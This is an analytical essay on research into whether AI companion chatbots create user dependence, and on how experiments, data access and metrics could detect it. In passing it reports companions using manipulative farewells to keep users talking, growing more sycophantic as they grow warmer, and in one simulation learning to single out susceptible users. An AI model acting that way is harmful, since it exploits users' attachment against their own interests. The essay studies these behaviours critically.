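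The paper describes people as twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session, but that figure is a ratio of odds. If 44% said goodbye after a month, it implies that about 28% did after a single session. That is a smaller difference, and it means many people say goodbye even to a chatbot they have just met. The warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Nearly 16% of those people felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. Some of them may have been hoping for a kind reply.

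### Too much warmth puts people off

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked with the moderately warm chatbot (λ = 0.5) and were lower with the warmest (λ = 1). Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. The pattern differs from that of drugs and alcohol, where a larger dose typically deepens dependence.

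A developer that adjusted a chatbot's warmth to get the highest user ratings would stop at about the level that also made users most attached, and the ratings would not reveal the problem. If the developer collected ratings after a single conversation, when the warm version's advantage is greatest, it would also overestimate how much people would like that version a month later.

Kirk and colleagues tested where current products lie on this curve by giving the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Another model graded the replies for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28, roughly halfway between the unsteered Meta model and the setting with the largest effects. If the trend has continued, typical models may now be at or past that setting.

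A single model did all the grading, and it graded one reply to each prompt, not long conversations. The cause of the trend is also unclear. Companies could be pursuing engagement, or they could be training on people's approval, which made a chatbot more relationship-seeking in the preference-tuning experiment described earlier.

The effects of warmth and flattery are hard to separate in this trial because the steering vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. Scores on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a somewhat wider range than participants experienced. People who grew attached to the warm chatbot may have been responding partly to being agreed with. This hardly matters for judging real companions, which tend to be both warm and flattering, but a developer who wants to keep the warmth without the dependence needs to know which of the two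 causes it, and the trial doesn't show that.

People noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but this had almost no effect on their health or how much they liked it, and moved them only slightly towards seeing it as a friend. Warmth moved them much further, by 14.5 points on a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend". It also raised their agreement that AI seems conscious by 11 points and their belief that AI really is conscious by about 5, though most still thought it wasn't. People who half believe a companion has feelings may find it harder to leave.

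### One extra case in eleven

Averages could hide a few people who were in trouble, so Kirk and colleagues also checked whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

They treat the second row as a possible sign of dependence. To find out whether companionship causes it, they compared people who discussed emotional matters with a warm chatbot, the experience most like having a companion, to people who debated policy with a cold one. The first group had one more case of the pattern per 11 people than the second. Warmth alone and emotional conversation alone each produced one extra case per 23 people.

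These figures imply that about 27% of the companion-like group showed the pattern, compared with about 18% of the people who argued about UK policy with an impersonal AI. It seems unlikely that nearly a fifth of the second group were becoming dependent, so the pattern must often have a more ordinary cause, such as getting slightly bored with a daily task but still being a little sorry when it ended.

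The classification also considers only direction. Somebody whose liking dropped by one point and whose sadness rose by one point counts the same as somebody who had come to dislike the chatbot and couldn't bear to lose it. Average ratings of how engaging it was drifted down with the warm versions and up with the cold ones, so a small shift in many people would be enough to change how some of them were classified. "One extra case per 11 people" may therefore describe a slight change in many participants, and it doesn't mean that one in 11 developed a problem. Random assignment makes it fairly safe to say that companion-like conversations caused the difference, but it is much less clear how much they affected any individual.

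### No better off than whom?

Although demand rose, the warm versions of the companion made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection at the start and end of the month. Given the margins of error, an average effect larger than a tenth of the usual spread between people is unlikely.

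People who talked about their feelings for a month had slightly worse emotional health at the end than people who talked about policy. The gap was 0.06 standard deviations, too small for a person to notice. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people who had only one session. The emotional conversation group was doing about as well as the single-session group, and the policy group was doing better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have used for something more beneficial.

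That interpretation is shaky. The trial did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single conversation, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Because every participant talked to a chatbot at least once, the randomized part of the trial can show that a warm chatbot was no better for people's health than a cold one, but not whether either was better than no chatbot. The chatbot was also a general-purpose model, and one built for therapy might have helped more.

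A defender of companions could fairly argue that depression scores are the wrong test for people who want entertainment. Nobody expects a month of reading novels to improve those scores, and 93% of participants said they enjoyed the study. The argument is weaker for products that promise to relieve loneliness, because the questionnaires also measured loneliness and showed no improvement from the warmth.

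The trial's largest limitation is that participants couldn't choose how much to use the companion. They earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing each week, and the researchers decided when they talked and for roughly how long, so nobody could binge, cut back or try to quit. If using a companion makes people want more of it, the clearest sign would be that they use it more when they are free to choose, which this trial couldn't measure.

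### What people did when the payments stopped

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing the New York Times word games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword. Four weeks after the trial ended, they asked whether the participants had continued.

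| Four weeks later | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 65 | 65 |
| Had carried on for at least a few days | 14 (22%) | 40 (62%) |
| Were still going | 6 (9%) | 26 (40%) |

On this evidence, three weeks of using Replika, a popular companion app, is much less habit-forming than three weeks of playing Wordle. Guingrich and Graziano had predicted only that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games.

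The word games are a demanding comparison because they offer a new puzzle each morning and millions of people play them by choice. A companion could be less habit-forming than Wordle and still do harm, though enjoying a daily crossword isn't dependence. The participants had not gone looking for a companion, and the researchers asked them not to tell it anything sensitive, which may have kept them from growing close to it. Six people still using Replika is also too few to reveal whether any of them wished they could stop.

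Still, the result is a serious problem for any claim that companions generally make people want more of them. Kirk and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, whereas four in five of Guingrich and Graziano's stopped using a companion already installed on their phones. The two trials used different chatbots and different people, so they don't flatly contradict each other. But Kirk and colleagues' participants were reporting intentions, which are a poor guide to behaviour.

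Another finding weakly suggests the opposite. After one and two weeks, people with Replika agreed more strongly than the word-game players that they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". The gap was about half a point on a five-point scale and had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the questions didn't specify people, and a chatbot can also provide conversation and support, so the answers could equally reflect a growing desire to use Replika.

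Earlier trials that Guingrich and Graziano describe also don't suggest that talking to a chatbot makes people want to do it much more. Croes and Antheunis (2021) had 118 people talk to an older chatbot, Mitsuku, seven times in three weeks. They liked it less each time and told it less about themselves. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues (2025), people encouraged to use modern chatbots for emotional conversations became more attached to them but not more dependent on them.

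### Heavy users of ChatGPT

People who use chatbots most score higher on measures of dependence. The best-known evidence comes from a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, introduced in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. These differences had no significant effect on people's psychosocial outcomes (see the section on loneliness).

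Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes. Those who talked for longer ended up lonelier, socialised less, and had higher scores for emotional dependence and problematic use. This result came from a randomized trial, and news reports often present it that way, but the trial did not randomize how long people talked. Long conversations might make people dependent, or people who were already becoming dependent might talk for longer. Guingrich and Graziano add that the associations were small.

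The trial had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but either change could have happened without the chatbot. In an earlier experiment, loneliness fell even among people who only answered daily questions about it.

Averages may miss severe dependence in a small number of users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined the trial with an automated analysis of ChatGPT conversations, and found that emotional conversations were uncommon overall and concentrated among a small number of users. If one user in a hundred became badly dependent, a trial with 981 participants would include about ten of them, spread over nine groups, and the averages would barely change. A trial of this size can rule out a moderate effect on everybody more easily than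 a severe effect on a few.

### Is it addiction?

Some teenagers describe their use of companion chatbots in a way that sounds like addiction. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) is a study of what teenagers wrote online about their own overuse. Their 318 posts contained all six components that psychologists associate with behavioural addiction, according to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*. They wrote about needing more and more time with the chatbot, feeling anxious or incomplete without it, and quitting only to return days or weeks later.

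These accounts are good evidence that such cases exist, but they can't show how common the cases are, because people who use a chatbot happily have little reason to post about overusing it. All six components appeared somewhere in the 318 posts, but that doesn't show that any one teenager had all six. Namvarpour and colleagues also found that some teenagers stopped, commonly after they recognised the harm, got back into offline life, or ran into new restrictions on the app.

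Questionnaires should be better at measuring how common the problem is, but some seem to define it too broadly. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed "light to moderate dependence". With a figure that high, the scale is probably counting ordinary regular use as dependence.

The definition of addiction is also a problem. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, another review, cites a study that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping. Under such a definition, someone who is very fond of a companion already meets one of the two criteria. Critics including Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues (2025) object to the idea of chatbot addiction because there is too little evidence that people given the label suffer the negative consequences or inability to function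 in daily life that separate an addiction from an enthusiasm.

When people with high dependence scores are worse off, researchers seldom know which came first. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* lists links between these scores and fatigue, procrastination and poorer wellbeing, all measured at the same time. Tired people who are putting off their work may simply spend more time with chatbots. The same review reports that among long-term companion users, stronger feelings of attachment went with less loneliness and better wellbeing, but those links don't show which came first either. Most research on companions has this weakness, according to RC Trust's *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (2026).

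De Freitas thinks attachment describes companion use better. Psychologists recognise attachment by four signs: people stay close to the other party, are distressed by separation, turn to it for comfort, and feel more able to face the world because of it. De Freitas argues that companion users show all four, though the evidence for the last is tentative. In one study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship they were asked about. Findings about Replika users may therefore not apply to the far larger group of ChatGPT users.

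If De Freitas is right, the danger comes from how a product uses the bond, not from the bond itself. De Freitas predicts that the manipulative farewells described earlier will keep people in the conversation longer if they are attached to the companion, because leaving then means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning something that seems to need them. The original experiments couldn't test this because participants had only just met their companion. A new experiment could first build attachment in one randomly chosen group.

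Another proposal concerns people who can't adapt when a particular companion changes or disappears. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, calls this "AI attachment dysregulation" and describes it as "a proposed distinction, not an established syndrome".

### Reliance that turns into overreliance

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI for support and for help with managing feelings, which may be healthy. It becomes overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the person's autonomy. For example, someone might let the companion make important decisions, or put it ahead of the people in their life. The definition doesn't depend on how much someone uses a companion, and whether overreliance hurts them is a separate question.

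The researchers labelled signs of overreliance and signs of harm separately in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They left out transcripts that were only role-play, since a character's despair isn't necessarily the user's. Signs of overreliance appeared in 63% of the conversations but in only about a tenth of users' messages. Signs of harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations, or about 12.

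Most conversations with some sign of overreliance contained no visible harm. Either the signs are often innocent, or the harm happens outside the transcript, for instance when a user goes to bed at three in the morning or stops answering a friend's messages. Nguyen and colleagues found that harm depended on how the signs combined with factors such as distress, deference to the companion and a lack of other support. They conclude that a recurring pattern matters more than a single sign, which means little on its own.

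Their data are poorly suited to showing such patterns develop. Only 63 participants' files had usable dates, and half of those covered less than about two and a half hours from first message to last. People willing to share their chats with researchers may also differ from people who aren't. The study offers better evidence that reliance and harm are different than it does about how one leads to the other.

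Dependence, as defined earlier, requires continued or growing use, difficulty stopping, and no matching benefit. Each part has some support. Kirk and colleagues found that making a chatbot warmer caused a growing desire for companionship, with no gain in health. The teenagers on Reddit describe trying and failing to stop. But nobody has yet shown all three parts in the same people, and when Guingrich and Graziano gave ordinary adults the chance to stop, most did so without apparent trouble. A companion AI can probably make some people want more of it without doing them any lasting good. The evidence doesn't support calling its users addicted, except for a minority of unknown size.

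## What data could show that a product is creating dependence?

The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment in which a company tunes its companion to increase engagement among some users, then stops and checks whether they still talk to it more than other users do. A company could run this in about four months, but outsiders would need its help. Without that help, they would have to start with weaker tests, most of which economists have already used to study doctors.

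### When adverts arrive

When a free companion app introduces adverts, each extra minute of use begins to earn the company money, though users are no lonelier than they were the week before. Economists learned a lot about doctors from similar events, which changed what doctors earned without changing what patients needed.

The simplest test compares users who see adverts with paying users who don't, before and after the adverts are introduced. ChatGPT is a good candidate because only its cheaper plans carry adverts. Suppose personal conversations became six minutes longer on the plans with adverts and two minutes longer on the others. Changes that affected everyone, such as a better model or a dark winter, would explain two of the six minutes, and the adverts could explain the other four.

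Longer conversations alone wouldn't prove that the company had changed anything, so an auditor could also send the same scripted conversations to each plan every month, each ending with a goodbye, and count how often the companion tried to delay it. It would be worrying if the delays became more common soon after adverts launched, and only on the plans with adverts.

Adverts also drive people away, which can hide the effect. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no adverts to a random group of users (0.5% of all users in 2022). *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) found that users who saw the usual adverts spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than this group. It also describes an experiment on the music service Pandora in which more adverts led to fewer hours of listening. The drop over 21 months was three times as large as a one-month test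 would have suggested.

Suppose free users talk to a companion for 30 minutes a day, and the company then introduces adverts and a redesign. If the adverts alone would cut use by 3 minutes and the redesign alone would add 3, the total would stay at 30 and neither effect would be visible. A holdout group that got the redesign without the adverts would talk for 33 minutes, which would show the redesign's effect.

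If free and paying users talk to the same model, a redesign affects both groups, so comparing them won't show its effect. The researcher would then need to compare the app's users with those of a similar app that never carried adverts.

Other changes can also affect the results. According to Rijo, Character.AI's first full month of adverts was July 2025, and in October it began restricting users under 18. A study of all users would therefore have only about three months of data with adverts but without the restrictions. A study of adults could run longer and use a second date, March 2026, when the company amended its revenue-sharing deal with an advertising provider.

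### Telling users how the companion is tuned

If people overuse a product partly because they don't know how it works, they should use it less when they find out. A company could test this by showing a random third of its users a notice saying that engineers keep the versions that make people talk longer, and naming three features they kept for that reason. Another third would read an equally long notice about how the app stores photos.

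Suppose the informed users then talked for five minutes less a day, mostly by ignoring the three features. Some might have taken the notice as a hint to cut down, much as the Chinese doctors may have taken a patient's remark to mean that the patient didn't want drugs. Others might dislike being experimented on. The last third of users could therefore get a notice saying that engineers test different versions and keep the ones people find most useful. If these users cut back just as much, the reason can't be what the company optimizes for.

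Even if the notice made no difference, the product could still be creating dependence. Many people in the phone experiment knew they overused their apps and still wanted help to stop.

Researchers can also test whether the companion treats informed users differently. Johnson explains that a doctor who maximizes profit without influencing what patients want has no reason to treat informed patients differently. Auditors could have simulated users say goodbye, with half of them adding that they know companions sometimes try to keep people talking. Both halves would have to be equally firm about leaving, or the companion might just be responding to a clearer request. If the companion tried to prolong the conversation only with the other half, that would suggest it was influencing what users want. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot similarly learned to single out susceptible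 users.

### Outcomes the company can't influence

Most studies of companion users aren't experiments, so they need a check that the method doesn't find effects where none can exist. For studies of whether obstetricians create demand for their own services, the check was whether the method found an effect on the number of births, which obstetricians shouldn't influence. For a companion app, it could be whether the method finds an effect on how lonely users were before they installed it.

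Suppose users of an engagement-tuned companion are 5 points lonelier than users of a plainer one. If they were already 4 points lonelier in surveys taken a year before they downloaded it, the companion could account for only about 1 point. Researchers studying adverts could run a similar check by analysing the data as if the adverts had arrived three months earlier than they did, or by measuring time spent on a weather app. If either check found an effect, something other than the adverts would be causing it.

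HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research in which Replika users' Reddit posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than posts by comparison groups. The researchers also interviewed 18 companion users, who often said they had turned to AI during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. Those events could make anyone's posts gloomier. Matching people on their earlier posts would do little to rule out this explanation if a user went through a breakup and downloaded the app in the same week.

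### Conversations that last until the next advert

Dutch therapists' treatments bunched just past each fee threshold, which showed that the therapists were responding to money. Apps also have thresholds, such as a cap on free messages, a reminder to take a break, or an advert after every twelfth message.

Message caps are the least useful for this purpose. Users can see the cap, and many will use up whatever is free, so if many conversations end at message 50, that may only mean that people wanted more than 50 messages.

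A threshold that users don't notice gives better evidence. Suppose an app shows an advert after message 12, and 5% of conversations normally end at each message. Of 1,000 conversations that reach message 10, about 98 should end at message 10 or 11. If only 40 do, something kept the other 58 going. A surplus of endings just after the advert would prove much less, because interruptions make people leave anyway. The company could confirm the finding by randomly moving the advert to message 8 or 16. If the shortage of endings moved with it, users' ordinary habits couldn't be the cause.

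Break reminders can provide more evidence of what users want. Suppose 2% of users stop talking in a typical minute, but 15% stop in the minute when a reminder appears. If they don't make up the time later, many of them had probably been talking for longer than they wanted. Now suppose only 6% stop at the same reminder when the companion is tuned for engagement. Either the companion is making a useful reminder less effective or its conversations are better. To help tell which, researchers could ask users the next day whether they were glad they stayed.

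### More use without more benefit

Salaried Dutch therapists lengthened treatments by about 8% without improving their clients' scores. Douven and colleagues distinguish the benefit a provider expects from the client's true benefit, and assume that each extra minute of treatment helps no more than the one before. Under that assumption, if treatment gets longer and the true benefit doesn't rise, the client has already reached the point where more treatment stops helping.

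An improvement in well-being, however, doesn't prove that people are using a companion the right amount. In the worked example where the best length is 30 minutes, going from 10 minutes to 40 raises the user's total benefit from 25 cents to 40 cents, but 30 minutes would have given them 45 cents.

A finding of no effect is also informative only if the study is large enough to detect a realistic benefit. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut their social media use, overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. In a later study, quitting Facebook or Instagram for an extra five weeks raised it by about 0.05. As a rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, or about 2,000 per group for an effect of 0.09 and 6,400 for one of 0.05.

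Researchers also have to measure the right outcomes. The people paid to cut back mainly became less distracted and better able to concentrate. Their happiness, depression and anxiety did not detectably change, so a study that measured only depression would have missed the improvement.

Ratings of the conversations also cannot replace measures of well-being. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot might make people feel better about the conversation but also leave them lonelier.

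Flat outcomes also don't reveal a motive, because a company could sincerely believe that more use would help, as the Dutch therapists did.

### The carry-over experiment

A carry-over experiment compares people who now have the same companion but had different ones before. It directly tests whether the earlier companions changed how much their users want to talk.

The method comes from *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), a Google study of how the adverts people see affect their willingness to click on later ones. During a test, the two groups see different adverts, and the immediate effect of that difference varies with the season and with other updates. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for this with statistics, so they ended the test, showed both groups the same adverts and kept measuring. Any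 remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned during the test.

A companion AI company could randomly assign adult users to an engagement-tuned version or a neutral one for eight weeks, then give everyone the neutral version for another eight. Everyone would also use the neutral version for two weeks beforehand, to check that the groups started out alike. The numbers below are invented.

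| Period | Tuned group, minutes per day | Neutral group, minutes per day | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone has the neutral version | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Test: the groups have different versions | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| After: everyone has the neutral version | 36 | 30 | 6 |

During the test, the tuned version adds 10 minutes of use a day. Four of those minutes disappear when the company removes the features that caused them, such as a hook at the end of each conversation. The other 6 remain even though both groups now have the same companion, so the tuned version must have changed what its users do. If those 6 minutes bring no matching benefit, they count as lasting induced use.

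That would be a strong carry-over effect. In the phone experiment, about a third of the reduction in use remained during the three weeks after the payments stopped, and about a fifth during the next three. If companion habits were similar, only about 3 of the 10 minutes would remain at first. The company should therefore report the gap week by week, because a habit that fades in two weeks matters much less than one that lasts for months.

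The gap could also disappear at once, which would mean that the tuned companion was harder to stop using but left no lasting habit. Or it could reverse, with the tuned group talking for 27 minutes and the other group for 30, because people had grown tired of being kept talking. Google found a similar long-term effect with adverts on phones, strong enough that it cut the number of adverts in its mobile search results by about half over two years.

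The company would have to wait ten weeks for the first carry-over result, but Hohnhold and colleagues also devised a faster method. Each day, a new random sample of the neutral group gets the tuned version for that day only. In the example, these people would talk for 34 minutes, while people who had used the tuned version for weeks would talk for 40. Both groups use the same version that day, so the 6-minute difference again comes from their histories. The method works better for search pages than for companions, because few people notice different adverts but many would notice if their companion's personality changed for a day.

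The main experiment has a similar problem. When the test ends, one group's companion changes and the other's doesn't. Some users in the changed group might talk less because they are annoyed, and others might talk more to try to bring the old companion back. The company could instead move both groups to a neutral version that neither has used, and ignore data from the first two weeks after the switch. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the change would still be larger for the tuned group.

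Even a clear carry-over effect doesn't show that users are worse off. Allcott and colleagues point out that a habit can come from learning something useful. Someone who has spent eight weeks learning to get good advice from a companion may sensibly keep using it. The company would therefore have to survey both groups before the test, at its end and eight weeks later, asking about their loneliness, sleep, time with friends and whether they would rather use the companion less. Six extra minutes of use could be a success if people became less lonely, but would be good evidence of dependence if they saw no improvement and had tried to cut down.

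### People who leave the experiment

Some users will quit during the test, and looking only at those who remain can give the wrong answer. Suppose each group has 1,000 users. In each, 200 talk for 10 minutes a day and 800 talk for 35, so the average is 30. If the tuned companion is so clingy that the 200 light users leave, and nobody else changes their habits, the average among the remaining users is 35, so the tuned version seems to have added 5 minutes. Counting those who left as zero gives the correct average of 28, a fall of 2 minutes.

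Well-being is harder to track than usage after people delete an app, because researchers can record their usage as zero but not their loneliness. They have to contact the people who left, pay them to answer, and then estimate how much the remaining missing data could change the results.

The trial comparing Replika with word games shows how to check whether missing answers could change a result. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 14 people in the Replika group said they had kept using it and 40 in the word-game group said they had kept playing, but more than a quarter of the participants never answered the follow-up survey. If everyone missing from the Replika group had carried on and everyone missing from the word-game group had stopped, the totals would be 39 out of 90 and 40 out of 93, or 43% in both groups. So even the most extreme assumption only brings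 Replika level with the games. A difference in well-being of 0.09 standard deviations would not hold up under equally extreme assumptions, so it is worth spending money to keep people answering.

### Whether it is right to run one

An experiment that gives people a companion because researchers suspect it will make them dependent is hard to justify. The objection is weaker if the company's standard version is already tuned for engagement, because the company can recruit new users, give half of them a gentler version, and leave the rest with the companion they would have had anyway. This experiment would have to omit the comparison period at the start, which would require giving everyone a different companion.

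Companies routinely test different versions of a product without asking users, but an experiment designed to detect harm should require their consent. Kirk and colleagues got consent and ethics board approval for their trial of warm and cold chatbots, and monitored participants throughout. A company should also exclude minors and people in crisis, and decide in advance what would make it stop the experiment early. Users who know the purpose may watch their own habits more closely, which could make the effect look smaller. The comparison stays fair if both groups read the same description of the experiment.

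Ending the experiment could also harm participants. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) report in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that users who lose a companion to an update or shutdown get no closure, and that no platform has deliberately designed for such endings. A carry-over experiment would cause many such endings on purpose, so participants should know the date in advance and have a chance to say goodbye.

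### When users lose a companion

Companies have already changed or withdrawn companions without such preparation. In February 2023, Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, after announcing the change, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users found colder.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from around the two updates. In the month after each update, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Among posts expressing attachment-related loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

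Those are percentages of posts, not people. If a forum usually has 100 posts a day and 13 are negative, 40 extra complaints will raise the negative share to 38% even if everybody else feels the same. The larger rise among Replika users may reflect deeper attachment, but they also had no warning, and some had paid for what they lost.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o after the protests and later scheduled its permanent shutdown for February 13, 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to save it. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) mourned it as their "best AI friend" and wished they could have said goodbye. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the campaign reflected grief over an attachment rather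 than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable.

That may be right, but grief only shows that users were attached. Users could feel the same distress after losing a companion that manipulated them as after losing one that helped them.

To tell whether a companion had been helping people who stopped using it, researchers would have to follow them for months. If they recovered, saw more of their friends and were glad they had stopped, the companion probably hadn't helped them enough to justify how much they used it. If they were still lonelier after six months than similar people who kept their companion, it had probably been doing them some good.

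Character.AI's limits on users under 18 offer a better comparison. Users aged 17 years and 10 months lost open-ended chats, while those aged 18 years and 2 months didn't, and the two groups should otherwise be very similar. If the younger group began to sleep more and see friends more often, losing the chats would be a likely reason. Researchers could also check how many users return when they turn 18, though users could return out of either enjoyment or habit.

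Many teenagers probably gave a false age or moved to another app, which would make the measured effect too small. The comparison also couldn't separate the effect of tuning a companion for engagement from the effect of having a companion at all.

In October 2026 the company warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. A shutdown would have removed the app for all users at once, leaving no comparison group among them. The planned sale may be more informative, because researchers who surveyed users before the expected handover at the end of December would have a baseline for measuring the effects of any changes the new owner makes.

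### Who holds the data

To study dependence, researchers need several kinds of records about the same people.

| Record | What it is for | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Which version each user had, and when | Linking use to a particular design | The company |
| The model, instructions and reward model behind each version | Finding out what the company changed | The company, sometimes with a model supplier |
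| Minutes, messages, goodbyes and returns | Measuring use | The company, and partly the user's phone |
| Revenue and computing cost per user | Working out when more use pays | The company, and partly app stores and advertising networks |
| Loneliness, sleep and preferred amount of use | Measuring benefit | Nobody, unless someone asks |
| Offline contact and use of other chatbots | Finding out what the companion replaces | The user |

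Companies are best placed to combine these records. A 0.5% holdout group on an app with 12 million monthly users would contain 60,000 people. Facebook got complete survey answers from 13,449 members of its advert-free group, so a companion company could plausibly reach the 6,400 needed to detect a small effect. But five of the Facebook study's seven authors disclosed that they worked for Meta during the research. Outsiders can't repeat such a study, and a company may never publish a result it dislikes.

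Users can donate their own chats instead. Nguyen and colleagues analysed conversations from a survey of 303 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Of these, 167 agreed to share their data, but 37 sent only screenshots, which left 130. The researchers ran the analysis on their own computers so that no private conversation went to an AI company. Donated chats can show how a companion responds to a goodbye. But users can't donate records they have never seen, such as which test group they were in or how much money they made for the company.

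The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data to study risks such as harm to mental health. The rule applies only to designated platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so researchers can't use it to get data from Character.AI, which is far too small.

US regulators can demand records from smaller companies as well as large ones. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test their companions for harm. Such an order can cover internal targets and experiments, but much of the material stays confidential.

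A change of ownership can also split up the records. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the buyer will get adult users' chat histories but not the under-18 data, and anyone studying the limits on minors would need both.

Outside assessors could work inside a company. They would choose which outcomes to measure before an experiment begins, then analyse the results on the company's servers so that users' chats never have to leave the company. They would need a contract that allowed them to publish unwelcome results. They would also need to start early enough to ask users how lonely they are before the test, because they couldn't collect that baseline afterwards.

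## Which metrics would reward helping users instead of keeping them?

A company that tests versions of its AI companion needs a metric to compare them. Minutes of use and return visits are poor choices because habit can raise both even when users don't benefit. Better candidates include what users say about the companion weeks later, how lonely they are and how much they see other people. These measures are slower and noisier than minutes, and a determined company could game all of them.

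### Two versions, opposite winners

In a hypothetical experiment, a company randomly assigns its users to two versions of a companion. Version A ends most replies with a question and responds to "goodnight" by raising another topic. Version B helps with whatever the user brought up and then lets the conversation end.

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per day, first two weeks | 42 | 36 |
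| Users active in the second week | 61% | 59% |
| Rating just after a chat (0–100) | 78 | 76 |
| Rating of the whole experience, week eight (0–100) | 64 | 69 |
| Users who wish they had spent less time on it, week eight | 28% | 17% |
| Loneliness, week eight (0–100) | 36.0 | 34.5 |

A company that decides after two weeks will ship A, while one that waits for eight weeks will probably ship B.

The difference in minutes is also much easier to detect. If the standard deviation is 40 for minutes and 25 for loneliness, the versions differ by 0.15 standard deviations in minutes and 0.06 in loneliness. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, the company needs about 700 people per group to detect the difference in minutes and 4,400 to detect the difference in loneliness.

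Surveying 8,800 people twice at $3 a survey would cost about $53,000, less than 1% of what Character.AI spent on computing in an average month of 2026. A large company can afford that, though a small app may not have enough users. The delay is a bigger obstacle, because a company that picks a winner every two weeks would have shipped A and three more versions built on it by the time it learned that B was better.

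### Why longer sessions can mean less benefit

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, makes it possible to calculate whether a longer session helps the user. It has four quantities:

- v is the value of each reply while the thoughtful side is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained by doing something else instead.
- q is the chance, after each reply, that the thoughtful side stays interested.
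- p is the chance that a reply hooks the impulsive side, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

On average, the thoughtful side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) replies, and the user gains v − W from each. The impulsive side then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) replies, each of which costs them W. So:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

user's benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

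The table shows what happens when v is 2 and W is 1.

| Version | q | p | Replies per session | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10.25 | 9.75 |
| Harder to stop | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.927 | 0.2 | about 14 | about 13.5 |

Both new versions lengthen the session by the same amount, but one cuts the benefit by more than a third and the other raises it by more than a third. A company that recorded only session length could not tell them apart.

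If the company kept raising p in the original version, sessions would grow to 20 replies. At that point the user would gain nothing from visiting, and any further increase would make them quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever a platform changes only moreishness, sessions are longest when the user gains nothing from them.

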